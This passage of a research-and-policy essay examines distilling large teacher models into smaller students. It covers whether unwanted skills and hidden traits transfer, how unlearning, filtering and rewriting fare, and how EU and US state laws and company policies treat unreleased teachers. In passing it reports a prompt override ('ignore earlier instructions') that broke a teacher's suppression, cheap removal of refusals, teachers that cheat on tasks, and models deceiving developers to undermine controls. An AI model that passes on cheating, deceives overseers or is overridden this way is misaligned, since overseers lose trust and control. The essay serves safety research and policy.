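where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the normal starting scale. The suppressed model then teaches its damaged copy until the copy recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material. More damage made the skill harder to bring back and the repair more expensive.

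At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute. Getting halfway to that resistance took about 30%, which one commenter on the team's LessWrong post, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, described as "brutally expensive". The researchers replied that companies might have faster ways to distil, and that a company already planning to distil a model would need little extra compute to suppress a skill in the teacher first.

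The most realistic test used Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, about a thousandth of Behemoth's size, and a set of questions about biology and hacking that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The method made both subjects harder for the model to relearn. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by an average of 4.88%, and some rival methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. That is plausible, but they didn't do a larger run to confirm it.

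The post also reports a failed attempt, in which the team suppressed a small model's ability to tell children's stories involving trees and then distilled that model into another small one. The second model relearned the skill easily. Trees are hard to separate from the rest of a children's story, so a teacher that avoids the word may still reveal a lot about trees in how it continues a sentence about a bird or a garden.

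### Later work on removing skills

Several papers from 2026 try to make the removal of skills last without training a new student. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets less prominent components of a model's internal representations, and reports that less biology and hacking knowledge returned after retraining. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that moving a model's weights further from the original doesn't necessarily make it safer, since a large change may be random damage or may mostly hurt useful skills. If that is right, developers should be able to remove a skill more efficiently by concentrating damage on the weights that matter for it than by damaging all weights equally.

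Other work uses distillation to make temporary suppression permanent. The teacher in *DUET* (2026) is instructed to withhold what it knows about Harry Potter. That suppression failed when a user told the model to ignore earlier instructions, but the distilled student continued to withhold the information. Resisting a prompt is much easier than resisting retraining, though. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to steer a target model away from unwanted material, then trains the target to behave that way without them. Here the student is the original model, so Lee and colleagues' results suggest that much of the knowledge could still be in its weights.

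*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method, GRAM, that separates skills from the start of training. It directs what a model learns about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp into modules that the developer can switch off. In tests, this removal withstood malicious retraining better than unlearning did. The models had at most 5 billion weights, so it isn't clear how well the separation would hold in a very large one. If it held, a developer could use the full model internally and switch off the dangerous modules when training a student model.

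### Filtering and rewriting the teaching material

A developer could leave the teacher unchanged and filter the prompts it receives, for example by removing every prompt about hacking. Lee and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. It worked for English and Korean, which rarely appear in the same contexts, but failed for the children's stories. To explain the failure, they give the example of a developer who wants to keep the location of one of a company's data centers secret. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions it but keeps a harmless sentence about a data center somewhere else. When the teacher predicts the location in that sentence, it gives a high probability to both places, and the student learns both. Filtering by subject is also less effective in areas such as security, where OpenAI found that defensive work can teach skills useful for attack.

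Filtering by content means deleting unwanted answers after the teacher has written them. This should keep an explicit recipe for a poison out of the data, but it is much less effective against a tendency, which can pass through answers that never display it. Prasanna and colleagues tested this kind of filtering on the models with secret quirks. They used another model to flag every answer that displayed the quirk. The share flagged ranged from about 0.01% for one quirk to more than 80% for another. Students trained on the remaining answers admitted to the quirk about as often as students trained on the unfiltered set.

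A developer can also have a trusted model rewrite the material, in the hope of keeping the content and removing whatever else the teacher put there. Prasanna and colleagues measured how well rewriting did both. Their student was a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The teacher was a Qwen model that was better at mathematics and had been instructed to love owls, wolves or elephants. It answered a mixture of chat requests and olympiad problems. The researchers deleted answers that mentioned the animal or anything closely related to it, then had the original Llama model rewrite the rest.

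| What the Llama model rewrote | Student's mathematics score | How often the student named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 34% |
| The prompts | 78% | 22% |
| The answers, a passage at a time | 73% | 11% |
| The answers, all at once | 53% | 5% |

Rewriting whole answers almost eliminated the preference, but the rewritten solutions were often much shorter, and the student learned much less. Rewriting only the prompts removed about a third of the preference without reducing what the student learned.

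Repeating a smaller set of examples worked better than any rewriting. Students that saw 1,000 examples sixteen times, instead of 16,000 examples once, named the animal only 2% of the time and did just as well at mathematics. Perhaps they memorised particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern that runs through a larger set. Prasanna and colleagues don't know whether the effect would extend to real misalignment.

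They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the student is trained with an instruction such as "You love owls" and then used without it. Because the instruction already accounts for the preference in the data, the student is less likely to adopt that preference as its own. This worked well when the instruction stated the preference exactly, but an instruction about loving animals in general was too vague. A developer could use this method against a trait it had found in the teacher, but would have little idea what instruction to write for a trait it hadn't found.

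Yanagisawa and colleagues found some evidence that students pick up useful skills and unwanted traits at different rates. When the researchers gradually relaxed a penalty that kept students close to their original behavior, mathematics scores rose and began to level off while the animal preference was still growing. A moderate penalty therefore kept most of the benefit. In another test, their method let students learn from worked solutions in French and still answer English questions in English.

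These traits had nothing to do with the skill being taught. A love of owls, for example, contributes nothing to an olympiad proof, so a filter can remove it without making the proof worse. But when a teacher cuts corners on programming tasks, the shortcuts are in the programs themselves, and a faithful rewrite would preserve them.

### Changing the student

Choosing a student from a different model family weakens hidden transfer but doesn't reliably stop it. A preference for owls, wolves or elephants passed from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student, even though the quirks in the same study passed poorly to a Llama student with different starting weights. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that an animal preference is easier to pass on, or that the student learned to mention the animal more readily without preferring it. Skills also pass between families. Qwen and Llama models learned to reason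 very effectively from DeepSeek's R1, and a dangerous skill written out in the same detail would presumably pass as well.

A developer could also train the student for one job. A commenter on Lee and colleagues' post imagined removing everything unrelated to accounting from a frontier model, leaving an accounting bot that would be confused by chemistry questions. Someone guessed in reply that such a bot would beat a model trained only on accounting material, but nobody in the discussion had tested this.

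There is better evidence that a student can learn a narrow subject. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) trained specialists from an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and used their written explanations to teach students. Better specialists produced better students, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and the student beat its specialist in 12 of 27 comparisons. However, teaching a model one subject doesn't necessarily restrict it to that subject. In one experiment, adding more specialist data caused only minimal losses outside the domain. This helps most users, but it means that a student built on a general model keeps that model's general skills, including any dangerous ones.

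According to *ReAD* (2026), most work on distilling a particular skill assumes that targeting that skill is enough, and rarely examines the effects on other skills. To get a truly narrow student, a developer would have to start from random weights and teach it language and reasoning without the unwanted subjects, which brings back the cost of training from scratch.

### Reduced cyber skill in Claude Opus 4.7

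Anthropic has tried to hold back one skill in a commercial model. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, it conceded that the model trailed Claude Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic said that Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities were less advanced than Mythos Preview's, and that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Its announcement doesn't describe the method or mention distillation, so the company might have filtered data, changed the rewards, used unlearning or done something else.

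In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi reports the test results from the model's system card. Cybench is a set of security challenges, CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, and the Firefox test measures whether it can turn flaws in the browser into working attacks.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
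| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, complete attack | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox, partial attack | 22.8% | 45.2% | Not given |

Opus 4.7's results are only partly consistent with a successful reduction. It was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at ordinary programming but no better on two of these tests, and it almost never completed a Firefox attack. However, partial Firefox attacks nearly doubled, and the huge gap to Mythos Preview on complete attacks already existed with Opus 4.6, so the new training can't be its main cause. Small differences between the scores also mean little, because reported scores for the same model vary. An online account of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 3*, puts Opus 4.6 at 67% on CyberGym, seven points below its score in the later card.

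Anthropic would have to publish results for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort to show what difference it made. Outsiders who guess that Mythos Preview was the teacher model for Opus 4.7 could read the scores as a case where useful skills were passed on and attack skills were not, but they would first need evidence that Mythos Preview was the teacher.

Anthropic supplemented the reduction with safeguards in Opus 4.7 that detect and block high-risk security requests, and it let security professionals apply for permission to do legitimate work. In September, Anthropic said that two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. According to the company, Claude Opus 5.5 followed with safeguards of a similar class to Fable 5.1's.

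### Comparison with microscope AI

Microscope AI is another way to try to get useful knowledge from a model without the danger. Researchers study the model's internals instead of deploying it, and they can decide whom to tell what they learn, whereas distillation makes the knowledge available to everyone who uses the student model.

The researcher can also check the knowledge before passing it on, but this doesn't work for soft targets. In the data center example, a reviewer would see a harmless sentence about one location, while the probability that revealed the other location was in a long list of numbers. Short written explanations are easier to check because a reviewer can read each one and remove whatever shouldn't be passed on.

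The repetition experiment makes such review look more practical. At five minutes each, one person could read 1,000 examples in about two weeks, while 16,000 would take more than seven months. Olympiad solutions would take longer to read, and a company teaching a model many subjects would need many more examples, but a small team could still do the work.

The two methods also differ in whether they pass on unwanted habits. A researcher who learns a chess principle from a model's internals may misunderstand what the model has learned, but doesn't pick up its habits, such as flattery. A student model can acquire its teacher's habits along with the principle. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, reading every explanation wouldn't rule this out.

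A developer could get closer to microscope AI by having the teacher write short explanations, checking all of them, and training the student only on those. The student would probably be less capable as a result. When Prasanna and colleagues had whole solutions rewritten in shorter form, students learned much less mathematics from them. Long traces are useful to a student partly because they contain steps that a summary leaves out, but those steps also make the traces slow to check.

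### When useful and dangerous skills overlap

All of these methods assume the developer can separate what it wants from what it doesn't. This is easy with Korean and English but not with defensive and offensive security work. In July 2026 Anthropic said it had not specifically trained Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains". If attack skill comes with general programming ability, a developer can't remove much of that skill without making the student worse at programming.

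A capable student might also recover what its developer removed. For example, a model with chemistry knowledge and good reasoning could rederive a missing procedure or look it up. Lee and colleagues reply that this would require longer, more explicit reasoning, which gives the developer a chance to notice. That helps with a hosted model, but the developer can't monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs themselves.

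A more general reply is that incomplete removal still helps, because it makes the attacker's work harder. If a model has merely learned to refuse, an attacker can restore the skill cheaply, as researchers did with Llama 2. If the skill is missing, the attacker has to teach it, which takes more computing power, suitable training material and enough knowledge to tell whether the result works. Many people who could undo the refusals couldn't teach the missing skill.

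How much this helps depends on the subject. In the arithmetic experiments, even a model that had never been taught multiplication or division reached about 50% accuracy under the strongest retraining, because the attacker had plenty of examples. Published security flaws and code that exploits them are also easy to find, so removing cyber skill may delay a determined attacker only briefly. Detailed knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen is scarcer, and less of it overlaps with what ordinary users need. A developer has a better chance of holding that knowledge back if it removes it before the student learns it, instead of relying on refusals added afterwards.

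## Do laws and company safety policies cover a model that only teaches?

Before distilling a teacher, a developer could test it or suppress a dangerous skill. As of late 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not clearly require either. They regulate very large models and, to varying degrees, what companies do with them internally. But a small student can fall below the size at which the strictest duties begin, and none of these laws requires testing a model just because it is used to teach another.

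### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a Behemoth-sized teacher, never releases it, and sells its student in the EU, New York and California in 2027. The teacher uses 288 billion weights on each token, and the student uses 17 billion, as Maverick does. Assume the teacher trained on 40 trillion tokens, Meta's figure for Scout, and the student on 22 trillion, Meta's figure for Maverick.

Most of the legal thresholds depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard approximation:

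$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The formula is for models that use all their weights on every token, so for these two models $P$ is the number of weights in use at any one time. A finished teacher needs only a forward pass to produce soft targets, and that takes about a third as much computing, or $2PD$.

| Use of computing power | Operations |
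|---|---|
| Training the teacher | $6.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Training the student | $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Running a finished teacher over all of the student's data | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at $10^{26}$. The teacher in this example is well above the EU's threshold but below the states' threshold. It would have to train on about 58 trillion tokens to count as a frontier model in New York.

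### The EU and the teacher

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a model on the market, which normally means making it available in the EU for the first time. A company that sells only the student may not have placed the teacher on the market.

However, the Commission's list of examples also includes a model that a company runs only in-house, if that use is "essential for providing a product or service" to others. Distillation might qualify, because the company could not have made this student without the teacher. But the phrase may cover only processes that are part of delivering the service, such as a hidden model that checks each customer's request. The teacher would then be like a car maker's factory robots, which are not placed on the market when the cars are sold.

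The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The company could argue that teaching is development work. A regulator could reply that the exception covers a temporary stage before a model goes on the market, so it doesn't apply to a model the company never intends to sell. The guidelines don't resolve this and are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

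The rules might also cover the teacher because of how the Commission decides what counts as one model. It treats everything a company develops "downstream" of a large pretraining run as the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. If the student is downstream of the teacher's pretraining, the two are legally one model, and the company must assess that model's risks from the start of the teacher's training. But a student like Maverick has its own large pretraining run, which suggests that it is a separate model.

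The rule is much clearer for the specialists that developers merge into one product. The specialists start as copies of the same pretrained model as the student, so they are stages in the development of that model. The same reasoning would cover a new assistant built on the base of a shelved one, as OpenAI plans with GPT-6.1 Astra. European law therefore seems to cover teachers that share starting weights with their students, which are the most likely to pass on hidden traits, more easily than it covers a very large model like Behemoth.

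When a company notifies the European Commission also depends on what it intends to do with the model. It must estimate the model's training compute before pretraining begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that planned to sell its giant model and later changed its mind would already have notified the Commission, but one that intended from the start to use the model only as a teacher might never do so.

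### The EU and the student

The student is easier to classify. Its $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ training operations put it above $10^{23}$, the level at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. The company must therefore write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and give information to businesses that build on the model. The documentation must describe the training process and data, and the EU's AI Office can request it, so officials could learn about the teacher even if the public did not.

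The heavier duties start at $10^{25}$ operations. They include testing the model for systemic risks, reducing those risks, protecting the model from theft and reporting serious incidents. The student's own training uses far fewer operations than that, so whether these duties apply to it depends on how much of the teacher's computing counts toward its total.

The Commission excludes the computing used to train a parent model for distillation, but it includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even for text the company throws away. If the teacher writes 100 answers and the company keeps ten, all 100 count. The guidelines do not mention soft targets, but their general rule is to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a finished teacher processed all of the student's data, the student's total would rise to about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, above the threshold.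 The total would stay under the threshold if the teacher processed less than about 61% of the data.

The answer could be different for codistillation, in which the teacher is still in training while the student learns from it. The forward passes that supply the student's targets are then also part of training the teacher, which the Commission excludes. Two companies could train their students on nearly identical targets, and only the company that finished training its teacher before distilling from it might have to test for systemic risks.

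The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of how much skill a student gains. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked solutions to turn ordinary Qwen and Llama models into strong reasoners. If a Behemoth-sized teacher wrote that many solutions at 10,000 tokens each, it would use less than 0.05% of the computing needed to cross the European threshold.

The Commission can designate a student model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute, but somebody has to notice the student first. The $10^{25}$ compute threshold may also change. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for these models assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and they warned that the threshold might soon be out of date. Raising it would keep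 the rules focused on the largest models but exempt more student models from testing.

Publishing the student's weights could reduce the company's paperwork, because a model under a truly free and open-source license is exempt from the technical documentation duty unless it poses systemic risk. The company would still have to publish its training summary, but the AI Office would lose one of its ways of finding out about the teacher, even though nobody could recall the student once its weights were public.

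### Can an unreleased teacher vouch for its student?

A company can show that it meets the systemic-risk duties by following the code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

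The code requires less work for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. For example, the company may not have to bring in independent evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a section on "safely derived models" in its example *Safety and Security Framework*. Distilled models seem like obvious candidates for these lighter requirements, since a student is usually weaker than its teacher.

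But the earlier model has to qualify as a safe reference. Under the code, it must have been on the market before the code was published, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The company must also know the model's design, abilities and tendencies well. An unreleased teacher would usually not qualify, because companies file these reports for models they are about to sell. The company could perhaps put its teacher through the whole process anyway, but this would not reduce the testing it has to do.

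Approving the teacher would not be enough to clear the student. The student must also score no higher than the teacher on relevant tests, and the company must know of no difference between the two that would increase the risk. A student that had learned less chemistry than its teacher but refused fewer dangerous requests could fail the second condition.

### New York's deleted distillation clause

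New York came closest to regulating student models on the basis of their teachers. As first passed, its RAISE Act covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the smaller model's computing cost was above $5 million, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The definition of distillation included training on a larger model's outputs to get similar capabilities.

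Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended law drops this clause. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts the compute used in a model's original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but has no provision for a teacher's contribution. Even adding all of the teacher's forward passes would leave the student in this example far below $10^{26}$.

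The old clause might have missed this student too. The teacher had to be a frontier model, and one the size of Behemoth would not qualify if trained on 40 trillion tokens. The student might also have fallen below the clause's $5 million cost threshold. Training it would take about 1.3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the rate the European guidelines assume in their examples. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $2.5 million. The total would be higher if training were less efficient, as it often is, or if a regulator added the cost of running the teacher, but $5 million was not an especially low threshold for a small student.

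If the company instead trained its teacher on 60 trillion tokens, the teacher would just exceed $10^{26}$ operations. The amended law would then apply to it, even if it never left the building. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it:

- reviews risk assessments before deploying a frontier model or using it "extensively internally";
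- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model's attempts to get around oversight;
- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering.

It must also send summaries of any assessments of internal risk to a new state office, normally every three months. The office keeps the summaries confidential. Running a teacher over 22 trillion tokens would be extensive use in the ordinary sense of the words, but the law does not define the phrase or mention training another model.

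The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that involve a frontier model "doing" something such as helping to create a biological weapon. If the small student provided that help, no frontier model would have done so directly. The definition also mentions development, so a lawyer could argue that developing the teacher contributed to the harm. But if the definition is read more literally, a developer could assess every catastrophic risk from its teacher's internal use and leave out the risk that the teacher's skills would reach the public through the student.

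The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. These incidents include a frontier model deceiving its developer to undermine controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not deception during a test designed to provoke it. A developer therefore wouldn't have to report a teacher that lied only in such tests, and could still train a student on its answers.

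### California and Illinois

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) was the model for New York's amendment and has similar gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that large developers' frameworks must assess catastrophic risk from internal use, while the report on a particular frontier model is due before the company deploys it. A model that only teaches never triggers that report. The frameworks must also cover the security of unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

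California does get some information about a teacher trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to Mayer Brown (2025), large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public, but a California State Assembly analysis records that lawmakers removed this requirement and made the summaries confidential. People who use the student would therefore not see them.

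Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028 under SB 315, which its governor signed on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires anything similar. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, directs the auditor to check compliance with a section that includes internal use. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which summarizes the later enrolled bill, lists both internal-use risks and annual independent audits.

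The audits can cover an unreleased teacher, but they examine the company's procedures more than the model. The auditor receives the materials reasonably necessary for the audit and reports on whether the company substantially complied. If the company commits in its framework to testing models before extensive internal use, the auditor can check whether it tested the teacher. The auditor may have nothing to check if the framework doesn't mention distillation, and the engrossed text does not require the auditor to run its own tests.

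| Law | Unreleased teacher | Student on sale |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear; notification and risk assessment if the Commission treats it as on the market, or as the same model as its student | Documentation and a public training summary; also testing and risk assessment above $10^{25}$ operations |
| New York, from 2027 | Above $10^{26}$ operations: a framework covering internal use, quarterly summaries and incident reports | No frontier-model duties at this size |
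| California | Similar to New York | No frontier-model duties at this size |
| Illinois, mostly from 2028 | Similar to New York, with annual audits | No frontier-model duties at this size |

### What company policies require

The state laws leave much of the detail to the companies, but New York requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If that framework promised to test every teacher model before distillation, the promise would therefore be enforceable. The main companies' policies have instead tied their checks to release, certain internal uses or growth in capability.

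OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model whose dangerous capabilities are rated "High". For a model rated "Critical", it also requires them during development. The framework also covers some agents that only OpenAI's staff use. A High model that only computed soft targets would not obviously count as deployed, so when OpenAI had to add safeguards could depend on whether the teacher was High or Critical.

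The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety review before the company launches a model that has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal deployment. A teacher model that writes training data for Google's next models might fall under that rule, but a teacher with dangerous biology knowledge might not if it has no unusual ability in AI research.

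Under Meta's February 2025 framework, staff were to keep a high-risk model unreleased and limit access to a core research team, which comes close to describing an unreleased teacher. They were to stop development only if a model was in the critical category. These instructions did not prevent the research team from distilling the high-risk model into one that Meta would release.

Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last one assessed, which could happen well before release. A powerful teacher was therefore more likely to be assessed under this policy than under one that required assessment only at launch. In February 2026, the company replaced it with a policy built around safety roadmaps and published risk reports. These reports can disclose a teacher's risks, but they protect a student only if the company finishes the relevant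 assessment before distillation.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Requiring one during training would suit codistillation better than a test at release, because a codistilled student starts learning before its teacher is finished. But the case would have to cover what the teacher could pass on as well as what it could do itself, because a developer could show that a model on an isolated machine can't attack anyone and still know little about the model's students.

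### Regulating the teacher or the student

In Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues argue that oversight should start inside the company. They note that oversight in other safety-critical fields begins before a product reaches customers, and they recommend extending companies' safety policies to internal deployment. Distillation strengthens their argument, because even a teacher model kept inside the company can affect the public.

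Checking the teacher has practical advantages. One teacher may train many students, so finding a problem in it could protect all of them. The developer can also look for a skill before it spreads, which matters most when the student's weights will be public. Checking the teacher also improves the student's tests, because testers know what to look for. In the Countdown-Code experiment, for example, a search of the teacher's answers would have exposed the cheating before it appeared in the students.

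The opposite view is that regulators should judge the product people use. A student may be too small to hold its teacher's most dangerous skills, and later training may remove some bad behavior. The student may also acquire dangerous skills the teacher never had. Testing the student covers all of these possibilities, while a safe teacher guarantees very little about a student that has since gone through its own reinforcement learning.

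Regulating every teacher would also be expensive. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists for one model, and most of them probably differed from their student in fairly unremarkable ways. Requiring a full assessment of each could discourage a company from splitting its training into stages, even if doing so made the final model better or easier to inspect. Companies would also have to reveal more about their methods, which is a disadvantage when competitors are trying to copy them.

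The strongest objection to examining only the student is that current law mostly uses size to decide which students to examine. Distillation exists to get more capability out of a small model, so size is a particularly poor guide to which students need examining. A better rule would apply when a company distils a frontier model into one it plans to release. It would require the company to record which model was the teacher, share the teacher's test results with whoever assesses the student, and run the most relevant tests on both models. This would take much less work than treating every internal model as a product.

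New York's original clause had roughly the right trigger, but it was so broad that it could have covered a start-up that trained a model on answers from another company's public chatbot, even though the start-up could not test the teacher or obtain its safety results. A narrower clause could apply only when one company controls both models. That would exclude adversarial distillation, but the copier in those cases is unlikely to disclose the teacher anyway.

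Enforcement would remain difficult because a finished student contains no record of which model taught it. If regulators tested only the student, they would probably not detect that a company had left a teacher out of its documents. Auditors with access to training records would be more likely to find the omission, but Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028 and cover only developers of frontier models. A company whose largest teacher was trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations would not need an auditor.
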